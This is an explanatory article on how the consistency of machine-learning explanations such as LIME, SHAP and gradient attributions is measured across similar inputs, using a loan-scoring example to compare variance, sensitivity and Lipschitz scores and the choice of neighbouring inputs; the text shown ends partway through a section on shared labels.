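# Measuring explanation consistency as variance across similar inputs, and how the measure can mislead

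## What does it mean for explanations of similar inputs to be consistent?

Explanations of a machine-learning model's outputs are consistent when nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that produces and tests such explanations, commonly check for this by changing an input slightly, explaining the new output and measuring how much the explanation has changed. If it has changed little, many researchers conclude that the explanation is steady, and some also conclude that the model reasons consistently.

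Suppose a lender scores loan applications with such a model. Two people apply in the same week with the same debts and the same short credit history, and their incomes are 41,000 and 41,200 dollars. The model gives both a low score, and the lender turns both down. In the refusal letters, the lender's explanation software attributes the first decision mainly to debt and the second mainly to credit history. Each letter would seem reasonable to the applicant who received it, but the two are hard to reconcile, since 200 dollars of income hardly seems like a reason for the grounds of refusal to change. The model may really weigh the two applications differently, or it may treat them alike and the software may have introduced the difference. If both letters had named debt, most readers would have assumed that the model applied one rule to both applications.

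### Attributions and the methods that produce them

A model *f* gives an input *x* a score *f(x)*. An attribution is a vector φ(*x*) that gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to that score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations, counts things like a table column, an image pixel or patch, or a graph node as features. The numbers may be positive or negative. For the first applicant, φ(*x*) might be (−0.02, −0.20, −0.05) for income, debt and credit history, and for the second (−0.02, −0.05, −0.20). The method that produces the vector is called the explainer. φ(*x*) therefore depends on the explainer and the model as well as the input, which causes most of the trouble in interpreting it.

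The simplest explainer is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would rise if one feature rose a little and the others stayed the same. In a linear model, these rates are the coefficients. Akhtar (2023) notes in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* that researchers widely regard gradients as the natural analogue of coefficients in a deep network. Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the model.

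LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) requires only the ability to query the model being explained. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by switching patches of an image off at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, gives a formula in which the fit minimises a weighted error plus a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of the fitted model are the attribution.

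SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on cooperative game theory, with the features as players and the prediction as the payoff they share. For each feature, it calculates how much the score changes when that feature goes from hidden to revealed, and takes a weighted average of that change over all subsets of the other features. Suppose a loan score depends on only two features. It is 0.50 with both hidden, 0.30 with only debt revealed, 0.40 with only credit history revealed, and 0.25 with both revealed. Debt lowers the score by 0.20 if it is revealed first and by 0.15 if it is revealed second, so its value is −0.175. The same calculation gives credit history −0.075. The two values add up to −0.25, the difference between the score with both features revealed and the score with both hidden. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate the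 average.

### Four comparisons under one name

Akhtar found that papers on vision models share one concept of an explanation holding up when the input changes slightly, but use different names for it: stability, continuity, sensitivity and consistency. The term "consistency" also covers three other comparisons, and a good result on one can occur alongside bad results on the others.

Consistency across similar inputs is how similar the explanations stay when the input changes slightly but the model and explainer stay the same, as with the two loan applicants. Dembinsky and colleagues call this continuity, as does *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series. For written explanations, it is often called consistency. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) defines consistency as whether a model generates consistent explanations on similar examples, then extends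 the comparison to several models.

Two runs of LIME on the first applicant can give different coefficients, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed, because each run draws different random copies. This variation is rerun noise. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review that sorts evaluation methods by twelve properties of explanations, uses "consistency" only for the absence of rerun noise, meaning that identical inputs should have identical explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues use the word in the same way. An exactly computed gradient of an ordinary network has no rerun noise but may still change sharply from one applicant to the next. LIME's explanations can differ between applicants for both reasons, and a single run on each applicant cannot separate them.

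A lender may also retrain its model, and the explanation of an unchanged application may change with it. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) makes agreement across retrained models the condition for trusting an explanation. If we remove an image from the training set and train another model with the same algorithm, the second model should on average yield a similar explanation for that image. For the class "panda", for example, explanations should keep pointing to the black area around the eyes. The paper proposes two measures of this agreement, mean generalizability and relative consistency, and uses them to find better explainers and models with better explanations. Explanations may disagree even when the explainer is not at fault, because two training runs may produce models that work differently.

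The last comparison applies two explainers to the same application and the same model. Two explainers can each be perfectly consistent across similar applicants and still contradict each other on every one of them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation had bankruptcy contributing positively and another negatively. 24 of the 25 thought the raw numbers were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model and SHAP returns shares of a payoff. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

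### The case for wanting consistency

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, stated the requirement in a form that later work repeats: "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". They meant input changes too small to alter the prediction much. They worried that a single attribution is a brittle basis for understanding, and they gave two arguments for requiring this consistency.

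One reason to want consistency is validity. If an explanation is to hold for inputs near the one it explains, it has to stay roughly constant across them, whether it is a heat map, a decision tree or a linear model. An applicant who is told they were rejected because of their debt will reasonably assume that the same debt would have led to rejection if their income had been 200 dollars higher. If it would not have, the explanation applies to little beyond that applicant's exact data.

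The other argument for consistency is that some explanations are themselves small models, and people want to use them to predict, for example, what the lender would have decided if the debt were somewhat lower. A robust simplified model can approximately stand in for the complex one, at least for similar inputs. An explanation that changes with every slight change in the input is useless for this.

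In a second paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) start from a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input, so that *f(x)* = θ(*x*)·*x*, where a deep network produces θ. This looks like a linear model, but without further constraints it is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. For example, the function *x*² has this form, with θ(*x*) = *x*. At *x* = 3 the coefficient is 3, so a reader would expect the output to rise by about 3 for each unit of *x*, but the slope there is 6. The other 3 comes from the change in the coefficient itself. A coefficient has its usual meaning only where it changes slowly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their networks with a penalty on the mismatch between the coefficients and the gradient.

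They test stability separately from explicitness (whether people can understand the explanation) and faithfulness (whether the features marked as relevant really matter to the model), and do not treat it as proof of either. Dembinsky and colleagues also distinguish these properties, and they rank them. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, is the foundation, because without it an explanation may be arbitrary. Stability comes after it and supports trust, since otherwise explanations can change "without reasons rooted in the model's behavior".

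An image classifier may rely partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different bits of noise mattering in different images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left open whether an explanation should include the noise in this case. For an engineer debugging the model, it probably should, and the explanations will then vary. For someone who wants to understand the pictured object as well as the model, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the explanation should include only what the model uses throughout the neighbourhood. The explanation might then have to be steadier than the model. That aim is defensible, but an explanation built to meet it is poor evidence of how steady the model is.

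### From steady explanations to steady reasoning

The link to reasoning comes from work on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computes with. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

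Jacovi and Goldberg identified premises behind existing tests of faithfulness, including one they call the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They attribute this assumption to other researchers and leave its merit for later work to discuss. They also point out that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would require checking a very large number of cases or even the entire input space. They expect no explainer to pass strictly, so they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, for instance within a neighbourhood of similar inputs.

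How to interpret variation between explanations depends on whether we assume that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar applications similar scores. If we assume this, the explanations add no information about whether the reasoning was similar, and a difference between them is evidence against the explainer. If we instead think the model may reach similar scores in different ways, we have to look at the explanations to find out, and we must already know that they are faithful. Low variation therefore can't be evidence that the explainer is faithful and that the model reasons consistently at the same time.

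It therefore helps to define stable reasoning independently of explanations. A model reasons stably when it uses the same rule or internal computation on similar inputs, whatever the attributions look like. Suppose the lender's model scores applicants mainly on debt if they earn less than $41,100 and mainly on credit history if they earn more. The two applicants get the same decision, but their incomes fall on either side of that threshold, so the model's reasoning differs between them and the two puzzling letters were accurate.

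*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) states the opposite inference openly. It scores a model by the average cosine similarity (a measure of whether two vectors point the same way) between the SHAP vectors of inputs with the same label. A score close to 1 is supposed to mean that the model is "reliably following the same reasoning", and also that the explanations fit human expectations, which is a claim about plausibility. Other work replaces the similarity with explanation variance, the mean squared distance of the explanations from their average, and the argument keeps its shape:

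1. Explanation variance is low across a set of similar inputs.
2. Therefore the model's explanations are stable.
3. Therefore the model's reasoning is stable.

The move from 1 to 2 depends on how the variation is turned into a number, because an average and a worst case can lead to different conclusions about the same explanations. It also depends on who decides which inputs are similar and what rule they use. If inputs with the same label count as similar, then all rejected applicants are similar to each other, however different their finances.

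The move from 2 to 3 can be challenged in two ways. A smooth model, one whose output changes little when the input changes little, might give steady attributions whether or not it applies one rule throughout. An explainer might also be steady because it responds only weakly to the model, so it is unclear how stable an explanation can be and still be faithful. Language models make this step harder because their explanations may be paragraphs of text or maps of internal circuits, and steadiness may not mean the same thing for these as for a vector of numbers. If low variance could have several causes, a further test is needed to distinguish them.

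## How is the variation of explanations turned into a number?

Scoring how much explanations vary requires one rule for measuring the distance between two explanations and another for combining many distances into one number. For now, we assume that the inputs that count as similar to *x*, called its neighbours, have already been chosen.

### Explanation variance

To compute explanation variance, explain every neighbour, average the resulting vectors feature by feature to get μ, and take the mean squared distance of the explanations from μ. If *Z* is a neighbour drawn at random, then

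V = E‖φ(*Z*) − μ‖², where μ = E[φ(*Z*)].

A squared distance between two vectors is a sum over features, so V is the sum of the variances of the individual features' attributions. This sum is the trace of the covariance matrix of φ(*Z*), which adds up the variances on the diagonal and leaves out the covariances off the diagonal. V is therefore the same whether the attributions to debt and credit history rise together or one rises while the other falls.

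The mean is a natural centre for a squared measure because it minimises the sum of squared distances. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) used this standard result in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* to merge several explainers' attributions for one input. It also applies to one explainer's attributions for several neighbours. If a lender had to send every applicant in the neighbourhood the same explanation, μ would give the smallest mean squared error, which is V.

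V also has a form that does not mention the average. Draw two neighbours independently and call their explanations φ and φ′. Then

E‖φ − φ′‖² = E‖φ − μ‖² + E‖φ′ − μ‖² − 2E[(φ − μ)·(φ′ − μ)] = 2V.

The last expectation is zero because the draws are independent and each deviation from μ averages to zero. So V is half the mean squared distance between independently drawn pairs, which resembles the original case of two similar applicants comparing their refusal letters. Independent draws sometimes pick the same neighbour twice. Averaging only over distinct pairs of *n* neighbours makes the result larger by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), which is a third more for four neighbours and a negligible difference for a thousand.

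The explanation of *x* itself does not appear in V. Suppose the original applicant's attribution is (0.6, 0.4) and all four neighbours get (0.1, 0.9). V is then zero, even though every neighbour's explanation contradicts the original. The general relation is

E‖φ(*Z*) − φ(*x*)‖² = V + ‖μ − φ(*x*)‖²,

so V leaves out any shift that all the neighbours share. Adding *x* to the set helps only a little. In this example V rises to 0.08, while the mean squared distance from the original is 0.5, and with a hundred neighbours V would be about 0.005.

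### Measures that start from the original explanation

Most published measures avoid this problem by comparing each neighbour's explanation with the original. Bhatt and colleagues define two such measures. In both, the neighbours of *x* are the data points *z* within a radius *r* of *x* for which the model gives the same output as for *x*. Average sensitivity is the mean distance between φ(*x*) and φ(*z*) over these neighbours, weighted by a probability distribution centred on *x*. Max-sensitivity is the largest of these distances. Both definitions leave the choice of distance open, but Euclidean distance is common.

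*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity over all points within the radius, including points that are not in any data set and points where the model's output changes. With the same radius and distance, this maximum is equal to or higher than one taken over only some of those points. Values reported as "max-sensitivity" in two papers may therefore measure different things.

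No one can explain infinitely many points, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from a random sample. The estimate cannot exceed the true maximum, but it may fall far short if the explanation changes sharply in only a small region. If that region makes up 1% of the neighbourhood, 20 random neighbours will all miss it about 82% of the time. Samples of 20 are common. DEEL's *Average Stability*, which documents a function in the software library Xplique, lists defaults of 20 noisy copies, a noise radius of 0.1 and Euclidean distance. That function computes an average, so missing 1% of the neighbourhood usually matters little.

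Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(*x*) = max ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*z*)‖ / ‖*x* − *z*‖, over all *z* within *r* of *x*.

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The measure uses a local version of this property because there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to have similar explanations. A weaker version takes the maximum only over pairs in an existing sample, for discrete data or data in which small artificial changes make little sense.

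Every neighbour is at most *r* away from *x*, so no explanation can change by more than L(*x*) × *r*. Yeh and colleagues use this to show that a finite Lipschitz value guarantees a finite max-sensitivity, but the converse does not hold. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the border between pieces. Suppose the gradient jumps from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 0.707. L is about 71 for an applicant 0.01 from the border and about 707 for one 0.001 away, and it grows without limit as applicants get closer. Max-sensitivity is 0.707 for both applicants, which makes it easier to estimate from samples.

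On the other hand, the size of the input change needed to alter the explanation may matter. Max-sensitivity is the same whether the grounds for refusal change after 200 dollars of extra income or after 20,000, as long as both are within the radius. The Lipschitz estimate is a hundred times larger in the first case. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists both kinds of measure in its online catalogue, along with "relative" versions that can divide by distances between the model's internal activations instead of distances between inputs.

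### An example in which the scores disagree

Suppose explainers P and Q both report how strongly debt and credit history counted against an applicant, and each gives the original applicant (0.6, 0.4). P also gives (0.6, 0.4) to three of the four neighbours, but gives (0.1, 0.9) to the fourth. Q gives (0.8, 0.2) to two neighbours and (0.4, 0.6) to the other two.

| Score over the four neighbours | P | Q | Steadier explainer |
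|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the original | 0.177 | 0.283 | P |
| Largest distance from the original | 0.707 | 0.283 | Q |
| Explanation variance | 0.094 | 0.080 | Q |
| Neighbours with a different top feature | 1 | 2 | P |

P's distances from the original are 0, 0, 0 and 0.707, while Q's are all 0.283. P is closer on average, but its worst case is much worse. P also has the higher variance, because squaring gives large distances more weight. P's one large distance adds 0.5 to the sum of squares, while Q's four distances add 0.32 in total.

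The calculation with pairs gives the same variances. Two independent draws from P's explanations differ with probability 3/8, and their squared distance is 0.5 when they do, so half the mean squared distance is 0.094. Two draws from Q's explanations differ with probability 1/2, and their squared distance is 0.32 when they do, so half the mean is 0.080.

P's average explanation over the neighbours, μ, is (0.475, 0.525). It ranks credit history first, although P did so for only one neighbour in four and never returned that vector. So μ can be a poor summary of what the applicants were told even when the mean squared error around it is low.

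Lipschitz estimates also depend on how far the neighbours are from the original. If every distance is 0.1, the estimates are 7.1 for P and 2.8 for Q. If we move one of Q's neighbours to a distance of 0.02 and leave everything else the same, including the explanations, Q's estimate rises to 14.1, which is higher than P's.

Which score matters most depends on how the lender uses the explanations. If its letters name only the main reason for refusal, the number of changes in the top feature is the most relevant score, and P does better. If the lender has to defend the largest difference a customer could find from the original letter, the maximum is more relevant, and Q does better. I would give little weight to the small gap in variance between them (0.094 against 0.080), because the four distances are far more informative.

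### Scale and normalisation

If we multiply every attribution by 10, explanation variance increases 100-fold, and average sensitivity, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate each increase 10-fold. But the order of the features and the relative sizes of their attributions stay the same.

Trivial choices can cause such changes of scale. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the gradient with respect to income by 1,000. If the lender reports its scores as percentages rather than probabilities, SHAP values grow by a factor of 100 and their variance by a factor of 10,000. LIME and SHAP values are also on different scales, so one explainer may have lower variance than the other simply because it produces smaller numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called their ratio "unitless" and advised using it only to compare explainers, since no single value is ideal for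 every application. But the ratio also grows in proportion to the attributions, so differences in scale can distort those comparisons.

One remedy is to normalise each attribution vector first. *MESD* (2026), a paper on whether explanations are fair across demographic subgroups, divides each vector by the sum of its absolute values and keeps the signs, so that LIME and SHAP vectors can be combined. The vectors (6, 4) and (0.6, 0.4) then both become (0.6, 0.4). Normalisation discards the overall size of the attributions, which may matter if, for example, one applicant's debt moves the score by 0.3 and another's by 0.003. It can also magnify trivial differences. The vectors (0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, −0.001) are only 0.002 apart, but normalisation turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are 1 apart.

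Cosine similarity also removes the effect of overall size. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. Two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1 satisfy ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), so if we scale every explanation to length 1, explanation variance equals one minus the mean cosine between independently drawn pairs. The same-label score in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* is therefore close to a variance score with the sizes removed. In the example, the mean cosine with the original is 0.911 for P and 0.932 for Q, so Q again looks slightly steadier.

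Rank measures go further and keep only the order of the features. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between two rank orders. With two features, it is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it flips, so its average is 0.5 for P and 0 for Q. It stays the same when a change in units scales all the attributions equally, and it suits a reader who only wants to know which feature came first. However, a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a complete reversal, and a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.51, 0.49) counts as no change. An image may also have thousands of pixels with attributions near zero, and tiny numerical differences can change their order.

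*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates attributions of a model's uncertainty, reports both cosine similarity, which compares direction, and Spearman's ρ, which compares rank, but neither measures the size of the attributions. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, which studies how explanations of text vary with the randomness of training, finds a similar limitation in correlation with a mean explanation. This correlation handles relative differences between words better than a signal-to-noise ratio does, but it cannot reflect the absolute relevance of a single word.

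For heat maps, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses mean squared error, structural similarity (SSIM) and intersection over union (IoU) to compare explanations of images at different radiation doses and rotation angles. Mean squared error is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of pixels, so it has the same problem with scale as variance. SSIM compares the two maps' visual patterns. IoU divides the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. It requires a threshold for what counts as highlighted, and it ignores differences in strength within the highlighted region.

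For the lender, I would start with unnormalised attributions from one explainer, in fixed units, because the amount by which debt lowered the score is part of the explanation. Comparing LIME with SHAP requires some normalisation, and it would help to report the typical size of the raw attributions too.

### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied their estimate to seven explainers: LIME, SHAP and five methods designed for neural networks, most of them gradient-based. In their first example, a synthetic data set with two features, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a two-layer neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

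They set the radius to 0.1 in the main experiments. They could not differentiate through most explainers, so they searched for the neighbour with the largest ratio using Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick each new point to try. The search was limited to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which were slower. A shorter search can miss a high ratio, so it would tend to make a deterministic explainer look steadier than it is.

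They trained random forests on tabular data from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data sets. They tested only LIME and SHAP on these models because the other methods need access to the model's internals. The text gives 200 test points per data set, while a figure caption gives 100. In an example from the Boston data set, two nearly identical inputs received considerably different explanations.

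The COMPAS data consist of categorical variables, for which tiny continuous changes mean little. A logistic regression was trained on these data, and about 600 existing test cases were searched for the pair with the largest ratio. This is closer to the situation of two real applicants comparing letters, but it does not cover applicants outside the sample.

They added random noise to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and explained the outputs of a convolutional network. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, in some cases dramatically. They also searched for the worst perturbation of each of 100 test digits and found that it affected all the methods, LIME most of all. They attributed this to LIME treating patches of an image, called superpixels, as single features, so that a small change can alter the attribution of a whole patch.

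The search was so slow on natural images from ImageNet that they ran it on only a few pictures. For one, a picture of a dog that the network classified as a bull mastiff, they looked for the perturbation that most changed the gradient map. The perturbed picture looked almost the same as the original, and the probability of the predicted class went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two maps were very different. This worst case for a single image shows that nearly constant output does not guarantee a nearly constant explanation, but it does not show how often ordinary noise would have the same effect.

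They concluded that most of the explainers were not robust, and that model-agnostic methods such as LIME were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. I find the first conclusion convincing, given the variety of data and models, but the second is weaker. They compared the arrays as the methods returned them, so differences of scale may have affected the ratios. LIME's randomness may also have raised its estimates.

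### Average and maximum sensitivity in 2026

Researchers still use average sensitivity and max-sensitivity. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) computed both for LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records the change in output. They used 32 data sets, three kinds of model and 20 perturbations per input. They also grouped the results by how well the models predicted, and separated inputs that all three models got right from those that all three got wrong.

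LIME usually had a lower average sensitivity than Kernel SHAP, the other surrogate method. On correctly predicted inputs for models with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) between 90 and 95, the mean was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP. Part of this gap may come from the different scales of the two methods' outputs, unless the benchmark put them on a common scale.

For feature ablation on wrongly predicted inputs, with F1 scores between 80 and 85, average sensitivity had a mean of only 0.268 and a highest value of 0.862, while max-sensitivity had a mean of 12.8 and a highest value of 72.6. Pereira and colleagues conclude that both measures are needed, because an explainer may seem acceptable on average and still be very unstable for particular perturbations.

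That conclusion is reasonable, but the results also show how unreliable a maximum of 20 samples can be. If one of 20 distances is 72.6, their average must be at least 3.6, so the highest average of 0.862 cannot come from the same perturbations on the same scale. For LIME, in the group with F1 scores between 50 and 55, the mean maximum on correctly predicted inputs was 0.132, below the mean average of 0.134, which is also impossible if both come from the same distances. Perhaps the benchmark drew new perturbations for each measure, or scaled the measures differently. Computing both from one set of perturbations would avoid the problem without extra computation.

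In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explainers on models that read documents using text, layout and images. Of their 17 metrics, only average sensitivity and max-sensitivity measure robustness. They ranked the explainers within each combination of model and data set, then averaged the ranks, because raw values can differ in scale between setups. The two sensitivity measures gave similar rankings. So the conflict between P and Q may not be typical of explainers in practice, at least when averaging over many inputs, though it can still arise for a single applicant.

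### Rerun noise and variation between inputs

If we run LIME or a sampled version of SHAP once on each neighbour, the variance of the explanations includes rerun noise as well as differences between the neighbours. Suppose Q is random and gives every applicant (0.8, 0.2) in half its runs and (0.4, 0.6) in the other half. One run on each of the four neighbours could easily produce the results in the table, including the variance of 0.080. In that case, none of the variance comes from differences between the applicants.

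The law of total variance separates the two sources. Let *R* stand for the random choices inside the explainer, and write Var for the variance summed over features. Then

Var(φ) = E[Var(φ | *Z*)] + Var(E[φ | *Z*]).

The first term is rerun noise, which is the variance of one neighbour's explanations as *R* varies, averaged over neighbours. The second term is the variation driven by the input, which is how much the neighbours' average explanations differ when each average is taken over all possible runs. For the random version of Q, the first term is 0.080 and the second is zero. For a deterministic Q that gives the explanations in the table, the two values are swapped.

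Running the explainer *k* times on each neighbour lets us estimate both terms. The average variance within neighbours, W, calculated with *k* − 1 as the divisor, estimates the first term. The variance between the neighbours' mean explanations slightly overestimates the second, because each mean still contains some noise. Averaging *k* independent runs leaves 1/*k* of the noise variance, so subtracting W/*k* corrects the estimate. With ten runs of the random Q on each neighbour, we would expect the means to have a variance of about 0.008 and the correction to remove all of it.

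This split is a good reason to use variance for random explainers, since average and maximum distance do not split in the same way. More neighbours also mean more chances of an unusual run, so noise alone can raise the maximum. The Lipschitz estimate is particularly vulnerable to noise because the differences between reruns do not shrink as two inputs get closer. If two runs differ by 0.283 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 283, even if the model treats the inputs identically. An optimiser searching for high ratios will tend to find such runs, which may have contributed to LIME's poor results in 2018.

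Rerun noise is easy to measure separately. DFKI lists a group of metrics that repeat the explanation of one input, some of which use the variance of the feature weights, and notes that only nondeterministic explainers need them. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* measures rerun noise in uncertainty attributions by averaging the similarity between an original attribution and repeats with different random seeds. The model's uncertainty estimate may also be random, so a difference between two runs may not come from the explainer.

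Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask whether attributions vary little enough between reruns to trust the order of the features. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which looks for small changes to an input that would change the prediction) and a random baseline. For each input, they estimated the distribution of every feature's attribution over the 50 runs and measured how much the distributions of different features overlapped, using a distance that is 0 if two distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap.

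From these distances they compute k-stability, the length of the longest list of top features whose distributions are far enough apart, with the threshold set at 0.9. If the attributions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance is (2Φ(*z*) − 1)/Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the gap between the two means divided by twice the standard deviation. A distance of 0.9 then requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Multiplying all the attributions by 10 changes the gap and the spread by the same factor, so the score does not depend on the scale of the attributions.

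SHAP did best overall. With a random forest as the model, its k-stability was at least as high as LIME's for every input in the churn and diabetes data, for 96% of inputs in the mobile-phone data and for 74% in the heart-disease data. In the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were nearly identical from run to run because it drew enough samples. DiCE often scored close to the random baseline. The results changed little with fewer runs, although five runs made the features in the mobile-phone data look more separate than they were.

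This seems to conflict with the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, in which Kernel SHAP was much less steady than LIME, but the two studies measured different things. Conti and colleagues kept the input fixed and measured whether the features' attributions could be told apart despite the noise. Pereira and colleagues measured how far the attributions move when the input changes. Sampling may also matter, because Pereira and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation on data sets with about 93 features on average. Its sensitivity scores could therefore include a lot of variation that would appear even if the same input were explained twice. Repeated runs on each perturbed input would show how much.

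Conti and colleagues also note that an explainer can reach the highest k-stability while being completely wrong about the model, for example by converging on arbitrary but distinct values for the features. Conversely, a faithful explainer may score badly if two features matter about equally, because even a little noise will make their distributions overlap. Drawing more samples reduces the noise and can raise the score, but it does not reduce the variation between inputs.

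## Which inputs should count as similar?

Every score in the previous section needs a set of neighbours, and the choice of neighbours can determine the result. Suppose applicant A earns 40,000 dollars and has missed 2 payments, B earns 40,100 dollars and has missed 2, and C earns 40,000 dollars and has missed 3. In raw units, C is closer to A than B is, at a distance of 1 compared with 100. If we divide each feature by its standard deviation, say 15,000 dollars for income and 1 for missed payments, B becomes the closer one, at a distance of about 0.007 compared with 1 for C.

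Suppose the explainer attributes −0.02 to income for applicants A, B and C, and attributes −0.10 to missed payments for A and B but −0.30 for C. With a radius of 10 in raw units, A's only neighbour is C, so max-sensitivity is 0.20. With a radius of 0.1 in standardised units, A's only neighbour is B, so max-sensitivity is zero, even though the model, the explainer and the applicants are the same.

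Most lenders would agree with the standardised version, since 100 dollars a year hardly changes anyone's finances. But standard deviations depend on who is in the data. If the lender takes on some very rich clients and the standard deviation of income rises to 150,000 dollars, the distance between A and someone who earns 52,000 dollars falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and that person becomes a neighbour. Standardising also assumes that a typical difference in income matters as much as a typical difference in missed payments, which is a judgement about lending that the spread of the data can't justify.

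### Noise within a fixed distance

The simplest rule is to add small random noise to the input and treat every copy within some radius as similar. This requires no other data and can produce any number of neighbours, but many of them could never occur. Noise can give a loan applicant 2.04 missed payments, or raise a debt while lowering the monthly repayment that depends on it. A model's behaviour on such inputs is weak evidence of its behaviour on real applicants.

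Categorical features make this worse, which is why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoided continuous noise for the COMPAS data. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) instead replaced each binary feature with a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03. Taken literally, this procedure would turn almost every 1 into a 0. They wanted to disturb only a few values, so they may have meant that each value flips with probability 0.03. Even then, with 50 binary features, about 78% of the copies would contain at least one flip. If "rents" and "owns" are separate features, some of these copies would describe an applicant who does both or neither.

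Small noise can also change the prediction. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of one image, and the model misclassified about half of the copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. An explanation of a different prediction ought to differ, so the misclassified copies are of little use for judging the explainer. Bhatt and colleagues' definition excludes them, but the 25 or so copies left in the last case are a poor sample of the neighbourhood.

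Another option is to vary only the features that should not matter. Conti and colleagues cite a definition by Gawantka and colleagues in which a stable explanation changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. This avoids penalizing an explainer for reporting a real change. However, the evaluator has to know beforehand which features are unimportant to the model, and people usually compute attributions to find that out.

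### Real neighbours in the data

Comparing A only with real applicants avoids impossible inputs, but there may be too few similar ones. Suppose 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over features that each run from 0 to 1, and two applicants are neighbours if they differ by at most 0.1 on every feature. An applicant in the middle has about 400 neighbours if there are two features and about three if there are five. With ten features, the chance of having even one is about 0.1%.

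Real data cluster, so a typical applicant will have more neighbours than this. An applicant with a rare combination, such as a high income and many missed payments, may still have none. The score is then undefined, or zero if the software treats the maximum of an empty list as zero. Zero is the best possible score. The lender could instead use the ten nearest applicants, however far away they are, but this compares the unusual applicant with people who are not similar. With either method, the measure is least informative for the applicants whose explanations are based on the least data.

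Kiourti and colleagues object instead that using the training set to define a neighbourhood assumes that the model has learned exactly the distribution of the training data, and that the data contain no impurities or bias. For example, two applicants may be neighbours in the lender's records because a clerk mistyped an income, and the model may have learned to treat them quite differently.

### Shared labels

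A looser rule counts inputs as similar if they belong to the same class. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) applies it to photographs of birds. Participants saw heat maps for several correctly classified images of the same class and rated, on a five-point scale, how far the maps highlighted the same parts of the bird. People are good at this because they can match one bird's beak with another's wherever it appears in the picture. But a model may recognise a species by its beak in one photograph and by its tail in another where leaves hide the beak, in which case the maps should differ.

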